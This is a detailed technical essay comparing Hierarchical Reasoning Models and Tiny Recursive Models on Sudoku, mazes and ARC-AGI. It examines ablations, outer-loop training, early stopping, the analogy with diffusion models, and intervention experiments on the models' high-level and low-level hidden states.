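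Both experiments removed the second module, the second state and the second speed together. Since accuracy didn't fall, HRM doesn't need any of the three to reach its current accuracy. But HRM solves only about half of these puzzles, and its gradient shortcut may limit its accuracy. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM with the same shortcut, accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 56.5%. If the shortcut keeps HRM near that level, a benefit from the hierarchy might not show until somebody removes the shortcut.

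### One set of weights or two

TRM has no such shortcut, and Jolicoeur-Martineau tested its parts more selectively. All the versions below make 21 network calls per segment, and their scores are on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Version of TRM | Sets of weights | States | Update speeds | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 2 | 2 | 87.4% |
| Separate networks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 1 | 7 | 1 | 77.6% |
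| Single state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |

Giving each state its own network lowers accuracy by five points. Both versions have two states and two speeds, so this result is evidence only about the claim that two modules are needed. It counts against that claim, but using separate networks also doubles the parameters from 5 million to 10 million. Larger networks overfit when they have only 1,000 puzzles to learn from: they learn the training puzzles without learning to solve new ones. A version of TRM with four layers instead of two, and fewer updates to compensate, also had 10 million parameters and scored 79.5%. The extra size may therefore explain the whole loss.

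Shakhvalieva and colleagues removed this confound by comparing shared and separate modules with the same number of parameters, again keeping both states. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku, while a shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. The team trained on the full set of Sudokus rather than on copies of 1,000 puzzles, which reduced the risk of overfitting and may be why separate modules no longer did worse. At most, then, a second module helps slightly on some tasks. If planning and execution needed different machinery, we would expect sharing the weights to hurt performance more than this, particularly on mazes.

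### One state, two or seven

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that two states are the natural choice because the model has two things to store, its current answer ($z_H$) and the reasoning behind it ($z_L$). Without $z_L$, the model would have no record of how it reached its answer. Without $z_H$, it would have to store the answer in $z_L$ too, leaving less of that state for reasoning. There is no obvious reason to divide the reasoning further. This argument doesn't depend on hierarchy, since neither state has to be more abstract than the other.

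The scores of 77.6% for seven states and 71.9% for one seem to confirm it. But both tests also changed the update speeds.

In the seven-state version, each of the six low-level updates in a cycle writes to its own state, and the seventh state holds the answer. Every state therefore changes once per cycle, whereas standard TRM has a fast state that it updates six times per cycle. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* that this version has no slower state that collects the results of a faster one. They tested a true third level, an intermediate state that changes after every two updates of the fast state. It brought no consistent gain in HRM, TRM or a third model, but they trained on a single graphics processor with far less computation than the published models had. All versions solved almost no puzzles, so the experiment can't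 show whether a third level would help a properly trained model.

In the single-state version, the network overwrites its one state seven times per cycle, each time using the puzzle and the current state as input. The output layer also reads this state. This design removes the second state, but it also removes the only part of TRM that changes slowly. The loss of 15.5 points could come from either change.

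### A single state that works

Glass and colleagues separated the two in November 2026 with STRM, their simplified TRM with fast and slow channels. It repeats one kind of update to its single state $s$ 21 times per segment:

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\odot s \;+\; a \odot f(\mathrm{norm}(s) + \tilde{x})$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\tilde{x}$ is the puzzle, "norm" rescales each cell's vector to a standard size, and $\odot$ means each channel has its own multiplier. The multiplier $a$ is the channel's rate. At a rate of 1, the network's new output replaces the old value. At a lower rate, the channel moves only part of the way towards the new output, so it holds a running average of many past outputs.

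STRM's 512 channels have fixed rates spread between 1 and 1/49. In the slowest channel, an old value takes about 34 calls to fade by half, which is more than a segment and a half. The output layer receives only the slower half of the channels. During training, the rates vary randomly from puzzle to puzzle, though this made little difference.

At their best checkpoints, STRM solved 92.1% of the Sudokus and TRM solved 88.3%, a difference of 3.8 points. Each figure averages two runs, and the worse STRM run beat the better TRM run by almost three points. The models had the same number of parameters and network calls, and Glass and colleagues tuned TRM thoroughly, so TRM's score is slightly above the published one. By the end of training, the gap had grown to almost 14 points because TRM's accuracy fell and STRM's barely did. On mazes, the two were nearly level at their best, with 94.2% for STRM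 and 94.5% for TRM. The maze result is useful because the other single-state experiments on these puzzles tested only Sudoku.

They then removed parts of their own design to find out why the earlier single-state attempt had failed. These are average Sudoku scores at the end of training:

| Version of STRM | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Output layer reads all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
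| Every channel has the same rate, 1/7 | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No averaging, every rate 1 | 99.3% | 55.0% |

The version without averaging is close to the single-state TRM. It solves almost every training puzzle and only about half of the test puzzles, so it fails by overfitting. (It scores lower than the 71.9% that Jolicoeur-Martineau reported, perhaps partly because these are scores from the end of training, when overfitting is worst.)

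This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that a single state has too little room for both the answer and the working. A model with too little room should do poorly on the training puzzles too. STRM also scores higher than TRM with half the memory, 512 numbers per cell instead of 1,024 across two states.

Glass and colleagues argue instead that a slow state acts as a regulariser, making memorising harder. In TRM, the low-level updates can affect the answer only through $z_H$, which changes once every seven calls. In a plain single state, the output layer reads the latest call's output, and training can reduce the error through that fast route alone. The table fits this account, since every removal raises training accuracy and lowers test accuracy.

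One could object that STRM effectively has two states. Glass and colleagues compare its fast channels to $z_L$ and its slow ones to $z_H$, and say that the restricted output layer reproduces TRM's split inside a single state. The number of states does depend partly on notation, since TRM's two states could be written as a single array of 1,024 channels, half of which change once every seven calls. STRM removes the nested loop, the separate high-level update and the sharp boundary between fast and slow parts, but it keeps a part of the state that changes slowly and supplies the answer.

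*Simple Recursive Model*, a 2026 preprint by Liao and Poggio, describes another single-state design that keeps a slowly changing component. They conjecture that $z_H$ helps for some reason other than representing a distinct level of information. According to Glass and colleagues, Liao and Poggio think it gives the network access to earlier steps. Their design replaces $z_H$ with an extra input that the model computes once per segment and adds to every update, so this input changes even less often than TRM's $z_H$. The only test was on Sudoku, where Glass and colleagues judge from a training curve that the model performs about as well as TRM.

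### Does part of the state have to change slowly?

These experiments support the claim about two speeds better than the other claims, though not in the form that Wang and colleagues gave it. STRM with a single rate of 1/7 has one module, one state and one speed, and it still solves 81.9% of the test puzzles. TRM solved 77.3% at the same stage of training, although its best checkpoint was better. Most of the gain over the plain single state therefore comes from slowing the whole state down. A range of speeds adds another nine points, but some of that may come from the output layer, because the published rule lets it read every channel with a rate of 1/7 or lower, which in the single-rate version would be all of them.

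Jolicoeur-Martineau also ran HRM with different loop counts, which gives weaker evidence on the same point. With one low-level update per cycle and one cycle per segment, HRM's two states change equally often. That version scored 46.4% on Sudoku, against 55.0% for standard HRM. The standard version also applies three times as many layers per segment, so the different speeds can explain at most part of this fairly small difference. Among the deeper versions, six low-level updates per cycle for three cycles gave 62.3%, and three per cycle for six cycles gave 58.8%. The version with six updates per cycle has the larger difference in speed and slightly fewer layers, which suggests a modest benefit from slower high-level updates.

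Slowing the low-level state can also help. Shakhvalieva and colleagues added a learned gate to their two-state model that lets each cell's low-level vector take only part of a proposed update. Sudoku accuracy, averaged over three runs, rose from 97.3% to 98.4% and varied less between runs. This improvement would be surprising if the slow high-level state were valuable because it directed a fast low-level one.

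STRM doesn't restart anything either. Its slow channels change a little at every call, so the low-level work never finishes a round and then begins again under a new strategy. The plain single-state model also had no restarts, and it solved nearly all of its training puzzles, so early stalling probably doesn't explain why it failed on new ones. Slow updates seem to help mainly by making memorisation harder, and they could do that whether the slow part held a plan, a draft answer or an average of recent outputs. HRM may still have learned to use its two states differently, since training can exploit a division that the task doesn't require.

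## What do the repeated outer passes contribute?

The simpler models that match HRM leave out its second module, its second state or its separate speeds, but they all keep the outer loop. They run a segment, carry the hidden states over and run the same network again. This could help during training, by training the network to answer from many different hidden states, and at test time, by giving the model more computation for each puzzle. If the benefit comes mostly from training, the model may answer almost as well after one segment as after sixteen, and the grids decoded from later segments would show little of how it solves the puzzle.

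### ARC Prize's experiments on HRM

The main evidence comes from ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The team first tested HRM on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where it scored 32%. Its developers had reported 41% on public tasks, and the team considered the drop on the high side of normal. The team then retrained HRM with one part changed at a time and scored each version on the public tasks using pass@2, which counts a task as solved if either of two attempts is right. To choose its two attempts, HRM solves up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured copies of a grid, reverses the changes in its answers and submits the two most common results.

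Three of the changes concern the outer loop:

- Replacing HRM with a Transformer of the same size, inside the same outer loop, cost about five points at most. The two models were level with one segment. HRM did better with more segments, but its lead shrank as the number grew. It also does more computation per segment, which may explain part of the lead.
- Raising the limit on segments, in training and at test together, had a much larger effect. Going from one segment to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.
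- Making every training run last 16 segments, instead of letting the halting head end some of them early, lowered the score by a few points at most.

Jolicoeur-Martineau summarizes these results as deep supervision raising accuracy from 19% to 39% and hierarchical recursion raising it from 35.7% to 39.0%. Those percentages don't appear in the text of ARC Prize's analysis, but they agree with the doubling and the gap of about five points described there. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a personal summary of the work, also gives the doubling as roughly 20% to 40%, based on the team's charts.

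The descriptions of the numbers are less exact. The 20-point gain comes from comparing models that used different numbers of segments in both training and testing, so it measures the effect of the whole outer loop, not only the training method. The 3.3-point gain is HRM's improvement over what Jolicoeur-Martineau calls "a regular model with a single forward pass", but that model makes one pass per segment and still runs many segments. A Transformer that runs only once scores 21.0% in Jolicoeur-Martineau's results table, close to HRM with one segment.

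On ARC-AGI-1, the outer loop contributed about six times as much to HRM's score as the hierarchy did. Jolicoeur-Martineau inferred that the recursion inside each segment is "not particularly important" in HRM, but it is important in TRM, the model Jolicoeur-Martineau built next. A TRM with three network calls per segment solves 63.2% of the Sudokus, and the standard TRM, with 21 calls, solves 87.4%. Both may run 16 segments, so the outer loop cannot fully make up for shallow segments, at least on Sudoku.

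### Training with the loop and running it at test

ARC Prize also separated the loop's effect during training from its effect at test. They trained one HRM with a limit of 16 segments and tested it with 1, 4, 8 and 16, then compared it with HRMs trained and tested with the same limit. When each model ran only one segment at test, the HRM trained with up to 16 scored more than 15 points higher than the HRM trained with one. Extra segments at test made much less difference, adding fewer than five points if the total gain is about 20 points.

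This split is rough because it leaves out the combination of training with one segment and testing with many. A model run this way would probably do badly, but the result would be hard to interpret because the network would never have trained on states it had produced itself.

It is less clear why training with the loop improves the first answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that deep supervision gives the high-level module more frequent feedback and acts as a regulariser. The loop may also work like extra training data, because the same weights have to produce the solution both from the fixed starting vectors and from the states left by earlier attempts. This may discourage shortcuts that work from only one kind of starting state.

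More outer passes per puzzle during training can reduce accuracy. ARC Prize confirmed that the halting head ends passes early during training on ARC-AGI-1, as it does on Sudoku, so the model often makes fewer than the 16 passes allowed per puzzle. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed early stopping from TRM's training, accuracy on new puzzles dropped significantly, probably, by that account, because the model spent too long on the same puzzles and saw too few different ones.

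The ARC-AGI result may not carry over to Sudoku, because the models learn the two tasks in different ways. A person solving an ARC puzzle works out the rule from the example pairs. HRM trains on those pairs beforehand, and at test it gets only the test grid and a learned code that identifies the task and the transformation applied to it. ARC Prize trained an HRM only on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, and it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, gave a trained TRM the wrong code for each task, and its accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

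The weights and the code must therefore already contain the rule when the test begins. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes HRM and TRM as networks trained until their weights encode a program for solving the task. At test time, the network only has to apply that program to a new grid, which may take little computation. In Sudoku, the rules are the same for every puzzle, but the network still has to work out what they imply for each new set of clues, which training cannot do in advance.

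### Which puzzles gain from more segments at test?

Wang and colleagues found this difference in HRM when they trained versions with limits of two, four and eight segments and then ran them for longer at test. On Sudoku, accuracy kept rising past the training limit, so a model trained with up to eight segments did better with 16. On ARC-AGI, the extra segments brought minimal gains, which they attribute to ARC solutions usually needing only a few transformations. Their Sudoku models had trained on all 3.8 million puzzles. The usual HRM, trained on 1,000, may behave differently, but Ge and colleagues also plotted Sudoku accuracy against the number of segments and concluded that the maximum number gives the best results.

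TRM seems to finish even sooner on ARC-AGI-1. Roye-Azar and colleagues took the checkpoint that ARC Prize had used to verify TRM's score, decoded its answer after each recursion step and scored the 400 public tasks, counting only the top answer. Accuracy was 38.25% after one step, 40.38% after two and 40.50% after four, and running the model for up to six steps did not change it further. The whole gain after the first step was about nine tasks. The same checkpoint scored 40.00% when they reproduced the standard test, so differences of half a point mean little.

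One limit on what this experiment can establish about segments is that "recursion step" may not mean a segment. Roye-Azar and colleagues say that the checkpoint has four "latent cycles" and the strongest published TRM has six. Six is the number of low-level updates in a TRM cycle, which suggests that a step is a low-level update. But they also describe the steps as those trained by deep supervision, which would make them segments. If the steps are low-level updates, the experiment covers only part of one segment, and the early accuracy is even more surprising.

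Voting is the other complication, because Roye-Azar and colleagues combined the answers from 1,000 altered copies of each grid at every step. Voting raises this checkpoint's accuracy from 29.25% to 40.00%. The correct answer can win the vote even when most answers are wrong, as long as the wrong ones differ from each other. Later steps might therefore correct many individual answers without changing which grid wins. ARC Prize's figures for HRM have the same weakness. Measuring accuracy at each step on single, unaltered grids would show whether later steps improve individual answers.

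Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared more kinds of task, using their own 13.6-million-parameter model, which has shared weights and two states. They trained it with a limit of 16 segments, or eight for ARC-AGI-1, and then raised the limit at test. This helped most on Sudoku and an arithmetic task, and made little difference on mazes, ARC-AGI and the Game of Life. In the arithmetic task, the model is given the numbers in an expression and the result, and must recover the hidden plus, minus, times and divide signs. The longest expressions have 16,384 possible combinations of signs.

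The two tasks that gained most are those where each unknown depends on many others and an ordinary program would have to try combinations, while a program can compute a shortest route or the next state of a Game of Life grid directly. One would expect this pattern if the later segments carried out a search, but also if they repaired a draft, because correcting one Sudoku cell can create a clash elsewhere. The small gain on mazes fits the finding that most of HRM's maze outputs are already valid routes after two segments.

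The Game of Life result is harder to fit with the idea that segments are steps of an algorithm. In this game, the cells of a grid live or die in each generation according to how many living neighbours they have. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model receives a starting grid and a number of generations, at most 50, and must predict the final grid. The number of sequential steps is therefore known exactly. In one training run that they examined closely, the share of grids predicted perfectly rose by about two percentage points over the first few segments, peaked at the third, fourth or fifth, and then stayed flat or fell slightly up to the 24th. The model predicted grids ten generations beyond the training range as accurately as nearer ones, at about 64%, and did not need more segments to do so.

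If each segment simulated a fixed number of generations, distant targets should have taken more segments. Some patterns may have settled into a short repeating cycle by those later generations, which would make them easier to predict. Each of this model's segments also applies 48 layers, more than HRM's or TRM's, so an answer after one segment already comes from a deep computation.

All these figures are averages over many puzzles, so a slowly rising curve could mean that every answer improves gradually, or that different puzzles are solved suddenly at different segments.

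### Does stopping early help?

HRM's released code uses the halting head in training but ignores it at test time. Two versions of a paper by Ge and colleagues, published about a week apart in late 2025, reach opposite conclusions about this choice.

The original version, subtitled *A Critical Supplementary Material*, reported that when HRM could stop at test time as soon as its halting estimate passed one half, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from about 55% to above 90%, which it called nearly perfect, while the average number of segments fell. Accuracy on mazes doubled. It argued that stopping early helps because HRM often finds the solution and then spoils it by continuing. The revised version drops the near-perfect score and concludes that early stopping doesn't improve accuracy.

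| Claim | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of early stopping on Sudoku accuracy | from about 55% to above 90% | no improvement |
| Best number of segments at test | as few as the halting head allows | the maximum |
| Benefit of the high-level module | unclear | not significant |
| Some hard Sudokus take only a few segments | yes | yes |
| HRM's training resembles that of a diffusion model | yes | yes |

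Stopping early can only help by preserving a correct answer that later segments would have overwritten. For it to raise accuracy from 55% to above 90%, as in the original result, the model would have to reach the right grid and then lose it by the sixteenth segment on more than a third of all test puzzles, and the halting head would have to stop it in time on nearly all of those puzzles.

If the network lost answers on that scale, average accuracy would probably peak early and then fall. Instead, both the revised version and Wang and colleagues found that more segments are better. Such losses are still conceivable, because training usually moves on once the model is confident of its answer, so the network is rarely trained to leave a finished grid unchanged.

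The score above 90% and the doubling on mazes both depended on the same change to the test, and therefore neither should count as a result about HRM. Claims that HRM "overthinks" Sudokus also lose their main support. The observation about the code, which Jolicoeur-Martineau and ARC Prize also made, still holds, and so does the finding that one module does about as well as two. The examples of hard Sudokus solved in a few segments are also still valid, but selected examples cannot show how common such cases are.

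Early stopping saves computation. Wang and colleagues compared a Sudoku model that used the halting head with one that always ran a fixed number of segments. The two were about equally accurate, but the model with the halting head used far fewer segments on average.

### How far does the comparison with diffusion models go?

Ge and colleagues argue in both versions of their paper that HRM is best understood as a relative of diffusion models, which generate most AI images. To train a diffusion model, one adds a chosen amount of noise to a clean image $x_0$ to get $x_t$, then trains a network to recover the original. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. A consistency model is a variant that learns to go directly from any noise level to the clean image, so it can produce a good image in two to four steps.

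Ge and colleagues point out that HRM's training has the same form. Let $F$ stand for one whole segment, $z^{m-1}$ for the hidden states that the previous segment left, $f_O$ for the output layer and $y^*$ for the correct grid. Then the two training goals are

$$g(x_t, t) \approx x_0 \quad \text{for every noise level } t \qquad \text{(consistency model } g\text{)}$$

$$f_O\big(F(z^{m-1}, \tilde{x})\big) \approx y^* \quad \text{for every segment } m \qquad \text{(HRM)}$$

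In both cases the network has to get from an intermediate state to the final answer in one go, and training treats that state as a fixed input. Training therefore doesn't reward a segment for producing states that would help the next one, which counts against the idea that early segments produce plans that later ones carry out.

The comparison also helps explain two odd findings. Training with many segments teaches the network to jump to the answer from every state, including the starting state, so it should improve the first answer, as it did in ARC Prize's experiment. And if training rewards the whole jump every time, there is no reason to expect the model to fill in a Sudoku a few cells at a time, as a person would. Ge and colleagues say that solving hard Sudokus in a few steps is unexpected, but less so if HRM is seen as a consistency model.

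Calling the match between HRM's training and diffusion training exact, with the source of the intermediate states as the only substantive difference, goes too far because that difference has several consequences. A diffusion model's training states are made from the answer. Each one is the clean image plus a known amount of random noise, so unless the noise is total, it contains a trace of the right answer, and less noise means it is closer in a definite sense. HRM's states come from its own earlier attempts, so nothing guarantees that they contain any part of the solution or that segment five starts nearer to it than segment four did. The errors differ too. Noise is unrelated to the image underneath, but a wrong Sudoku grid may result from a systematic mistake, which the network that made it has to detect. HRM's advantage is that it trains on the same kind of states it will meet at test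 time, while a diffusion model trains on artificial noise and then has to work from its own imperfect outputs.

HRM resembles a diffusion model in that both cut the gradient between steps, which in HRM are segments. TRM keeps this cut. Ge and colleagues are also wrong to attribute the resemblance to HRM's gradient shortcut, which cuts the gradient off inside a segment. A diffusion model normally sends the gradient through the whole network at each step, so TRM, which drops the shortcut, is closer to a diffusion model than HRM is.

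The last difference is randomness. A diffusion model starts from fresh noise each time, so it can produce many different images from the same request. HRM and TRM start every puzzle from the same vectors and, as Jolicoeur-Martineau notes, can give only one deterministic answer. This does no harm in a Sudoku with one solution. In a maze with thousands of equally short routes, a diffusion model could produce a different route in each run, while HRM and TRM are trained towards one stored route and have no random start to vary which route they produce.

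## Do the high-level and low-level states do different jobs?

Single-state designs can match the accuracy of HRM and TRM, so the models may not need two states, but training could still have given $z_H$ and $z_L$ different jobs. Wang and colleagues describe $z_H$ as holding a strategy, while Jolicoeur-Martineau describes it as holding the current answer. One way to test these descriptions is to give the model $z_H$ from a different puzzle. If $z_H$ holds a strategy, the swap might misdirect the model, but if it holds the answer, the model should output the other puzzle's digits.

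### How many directions does each state use?

Wang and colleagues' own evidence for a division comes from the participation ratio, a measure that neuroscientists use to estimate how many independent directions a set of vectors varies along. To compute it, one records a state over many runs, finds its main directions of variation and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each, and takes

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

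If the state varies equally along 90 directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 90. If nearly all the variance lies along one direction, the ratio is close to 1. A single strong direction can lower the ratio a lot. For example, adding a 91st direction with ten times the variance of each of the other 90 lowers it from 90 to about 53.

Wang and colleagues recorded HRM's states on 100 Sudokus, using a model trained on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles. They then repeated the measurement on the same architecture with random weights.

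| Participation ratio | $z_H$ | $z_L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained HRM | 89.95 | 30.22 |
| Untrained HRM | 40.75 | 42.09 |

The gap in participation ratio between $z_H$ and $z_L$ appears only after training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. As the number of puzzles rose from 10 to 100, the ratio for $z_H$ rose too, while the ratio for $z_L$ stayed about the same. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* compares this gap with the mouse cortex, where higher areas have a participation ratio about 2.25 times that of lower areas. In HRM the factor is 2.98. The paper calls this evidence correlational and adds that the obvious test would be to force $z_H$ into fewer dimensions, but the results would be hard to interpret because this could also disrupt training.

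An encoding of the answer could produce the same numbers. Every Sudoku has a different solution, so if $z_H$ ends each run as an encoding of the solution, 100 puzzles give 100 separate end points. These span at most 99 directions, so a ratio of 90 that grows with the number of puzzles is about what we would expect. A large movement that all puzzles share, such as the swing of $z_L$ within each cycle, would lower the ratio for $z_L$ in the same way as the 91st direction above, so its lower ratio doesn't mean that it contains less information about the puzzle. The comparison with the brain is also loose, because it concerns brain areas that handle a variety of tasks, while HRM's 100 "tasks" were all Sudokus.

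Structure in a hidden state need not affect what the model does. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), which studies the broader class of models that reason in hidden states, argues that readable or geometric patterns can suggest what a model computes, but only interventions can establish it.

### Four ways to interfere with a state

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports such interventions on the released HRM models for Sudoku and mazes. Rodrigues and Kang number the 16 segments as steps 0 to 15, and they changed one state at a time in four ways:

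- Zeroing sets every number in the state to 0, at one step or at all of them.
- Freezing stops the state from changing after a chosen step.
- Time-shifting takes $z_H$ from one step and inserts it at another step of the same puzzle.
- A donor swap replaces the state with the corresponding state from a different puzzle, taken at the same step.

They compared each disturbed run with a normal run on the same puzzle. The figures below are changes in percentage points. The Sudoku figures are for cell accuracy, which is normally 81.8% (78.3% in the sample for donor swaps). The maze figures are for the share of outputs that contain a valid path, which is normally 92% to 93.5%.

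| Intervention | Sudoku, $z_H$ | Sudoku, $z_L$ | Mazes, $z_H$ | Mazes, $z_L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at step 15 only | −26.0 | loss of 1.0 at most | −38.5 | loss of 4.5 at most |
| Zero at every step | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Freeze from step 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Donor swap at step 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Donor swap at step 15 | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

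Cell accuracy is a poor measure for mazes because most cells are walls or open space that the model can copy from the input. Zeroing $z_H$ at every step lowers cell accuracy by only 0.8 points, but it lowers the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, since one missing cell is enough to break a path.

### On Sudoku, the answer is in the high-level state

The donor swaps give the clearest result. When $z_H$ is replaced at step 15 with one from another Sudoku, only 11.6% of the output cells match the solution of the puzzle HRM is meant to solve. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine, or 11.1%. The matches amount to about nine cells, and every Sudoku has at least 17 clues, so HRM must be overwriting many of the clues it still receives as input. Rodrigues and Kang observed that the output shifts towards the donor puzzle's constraints. A swap at step 4 does almost as much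 damage, even though HRM then has 11 more segments to recover. This is what we would expect if $z_H$ contains specific digits, and it fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's description better than the idea that $z_H$ holds an abstract strategy.

On the same puzzles, swapping in a donor $z_L$ lowers the score by 2.3 points at step 4 and 0.1 at step 15. Freezing $z_L$ barely lowers the score at any step Rodrigues and Kang tried. The low-level state therefore seems to carry little from one segment to the next that HRM couldn't quickly replace using $z_H$ and the puzzle.

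TRM behaves similarly once it has solved a puzzle. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* ran a self-attention TRM for 512 segments and calculated the effect of tiny disturbances to one state at a time. On solved Sudokus, a random disturbance in $z_L$ shrank to about 2% of its size within one segment. On puzzles that TRM never solved, it shrank to about 31% and usually grew again over later segments, so the old contents of $z_L$ can still matter while TRM is working. In the same runs, changes in $z_H$ were linked to reaching the answer. Among puzzles that TRM solved only after segment 16, $z_H$ changed more in the solving segment than in any earlier one in 99.3% of cases, compared with 35% for $z_L$. The difference is smaller in the MLP version, at 99.4% for $z_H$ and 74.3% for $z_L$.

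Zeroing $z_L$ at every step is harder to fit into this account, because it lowers HRM's score by 19.3 points, as much as zeroing $z_H$ does. But HRM still got 62.5% of the cells right. If $z_L$ had stayed at zero, no clues would have reached $z_H$ and HRM would have scored near chance, so the low-level updates must have refilled $z_L$ after each zeroing.

One such reset does little harm, even in the last segment, so HRM can finish a segment from an empty $z_L$ when $z_H$ is already good. Sixteen resets seem to prevent it from building a good $z_H$. HRM can still build one when $z_L is frozen, even though freezing also removes any recent working from earlier segments. HRM may therefore need the old $z_L$ for something that stays the same throughout a run, such as the clues, or simply because its values are a normal size. Replacing $z_L$ at every step with the state from another puzzle would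 help distinguish these possibilities.

### Why zeroing once can cost more than zeroing every time

Zeroing $z_H$ only at step 15 lowers performance on Sudoku by 26.0 points, but zeroing it at every step lowers it by only 19.3. The pattern is the same on mazes, where the drops are 38.5 and 32.5 points. The size of the drop therefore doesn't measure how much information zeroing removes, because zeroing $z_H$ at every step should remove at least as much as zeroing it once.

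A likely explanation is that the two states adapt to each other during a run. When $z_H$ is zero from the start, $z_L$ develops without it and may take over some of its function. When Rodrigues and Kang zero $z_H$ only at the end, $z_L$ has already developed alongside a normal $z_H$ for 15 segments, so HRM has to process a combination of states it has never processed before. Part of the 26-point loss would then come from this mismatch rather than from the missing information.

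Neither of HRM's states comes close to zero in a normal run, because every block ends by rescaling each cell's vector to a standard size, and the random starting vectors are about that size too. Zeroing a state may therefore do harm beyond erasing its contents, and the result at step 0 suggests that it does. At that point $z_H$ contains at most part of one segment's work, and HRM has 15 more segments to make up for losing it, yet zeroing it still lowers the score by 6.8 points. A gentler test would reset $z_H$ to its usual starting vector, which HRM is trained to start from.

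Zeroing $z_H$ once lowers the score by 6.8 points at step 0, 13.0 at step 12 and 26.0 at step 15. Rodrigues and Kang take this increase as evidence that $z_H$ contains an increasingly refined solution, but zeroing it later also leaves the model less time to recover. Their freezing experiment helps separate the two effects because it shows how much $z_H$ still improves after each point. Freezing it near the start lowers the score by 9.1 points, freezing it at step 4 lowers it by 2.0, and by step 8 the drop is small. So $z_H$ hardly improves between steps 12 and 15, and most of the doubling in the drop from zeroing over those steps must come from the lack of time to recover.

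Even so, the zeroing of $z_H$ at step 15 suggests that HRM couldn't quickly turn whatever $z_L$ had accumulated into a good answer. If Rodrigues and Kang had zeroed $z_H$ after its last update, the output layer would have given the same symbol in every cell. Since 55.8% of the cells were still right, HRM must have updated $z_H$ at least once after the zeroing, using the puzzle and a $z_L$ that had been through 15 segments. That accuracy is slightly worse than the roughly 61% that a plain Transformer gets in one pass.

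The freezing results are weaker evidence of a difference between the states than they seem. The output layer reads only $z_H$, so freezing $z_H$ largely fixes the answer. This hurts performance mostly by preventing the improvement that later segments would have made, and it would do so whatever else $z_H$ contained. The finding that HRM can work without an updated $z_L$ is more informative because the design doesn't guarantee it.

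Time-shifting had small effects. Moving $z_H$ from step 9, 12 or 15 back to step 2 raised Sudoku cell accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and moving it from step 10 forward to steps 13 to 15 lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that later states improve steadily on earlier ones. The averages are consistent with this, but they don't show that the states improve steadily on each puzzle. A state moved from step 9 back to step 2 also gets 13 further segments, so moving it back is close to running HRM for longer.

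The small effects are still evidence about planning. If $z_H$ held instructions for one stage of a plan, combining it with a $z_L$ from a much earlier stage should disrupt the run. HRM instead continues normally, as it would if $z_H$ held a draft that any segment could continue from.

### On mazes, the low-level state matters more

Swapping in a donor $z_L$ at step 4 or later makes 43% to 56% of valid paths invalid. Swapping in a donor $z_H$ has little effect until the last segment, where it causes a 26-point drop. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that on mazes $z_L$ holds the route while HRM is computing it, and that $z_H$ becomes important when HRM outputs the result. On this account, HRM can correct a wrong $z_H$ using $z_L$ and the maze, as long as enough updates remain.

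Donor swaps do more damage than zeroing $z_L$, which lowers performance by at most 4.5 points at any single step. Zeroing removes information, and HRM can apparently rebuild $z_L$ from $z_H$ and the maze. A donor swap adds wrong information in a form that HRM normally uses. That information must have lasting effects, because a swap at step 4 still ruins many paths 11 segments later, although HRM receives the correct maze at every low-level update. So the contents of $z_L$ strongly influence the answer on mazes, even though HRM can replace them.

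The donor experiment doesn't establish that the influential information in $z_L$ is the route. The share of valid paths falls whether HRM draws the donor's route, mixes two routes or leaves a gap. The donor $z_L$ could also lower that share by carrying information about the other maze's walls. Counting how much of the donor's route appears in the output would test for the route directly. The Sudoku result is stronger in this respect because Rodrigues and Kang observed the output moving towards the donor puzzle.

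Freezing either state has little effect on mazes, but this doesn't help distinguish their jobs. HRM finds a valid path for most mazes within two segments, which leaves little improvement after that for freezing to prevent.

It is also unclear whether the difference between Sudoku and mazes comes from the puzzles or from variation between training runs. Rodrigues and Kang suggest it comes from the puzzles, because a maze's whole map is visible from the start and HRM can form most of the route in its first updates. But they studied only one trained HRM for each puzzle type. HRM's design leaves much of the division of work to training, so another run might divide the work differently. Repeating the swaps on several HRMs trained on the same mazes would show whether the pattern holds across runs.

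Either way, the results fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' division of roles. One would expect a separate planner to matter most in route finding, but replacing HRM's $z_H$ with a donor state partway through a maze run can leave the final path almost unchanged.

### How far does a change in one cell spread?

Planning has to connect distant parts of a puzzle, since a choice near the start of a maze can determine the route near the goal. If $z_H$ does the global planning, a change to one cell of $z_H$ should affect cells far away. Miyanishi and Morimura tested this idea in HRM and TRM with activation patching, which here means disturbing a hidden state during a run and measuring what changes:

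1. Run the model normally and record its states.
2. Run it again, adding random noise to the vector of one cell $v$ in one of the states.
3. Measure how far the vector of each cell $u$ has moved from its normal value.
4. Calculate what share of the total movement falls in the neighbourhood of $v$.

The result is their locality score,

$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} \lVert z'[u] - z[u] \rVert}{\sum_{u} \lVert z'[u] - z[u] \rVert},$$

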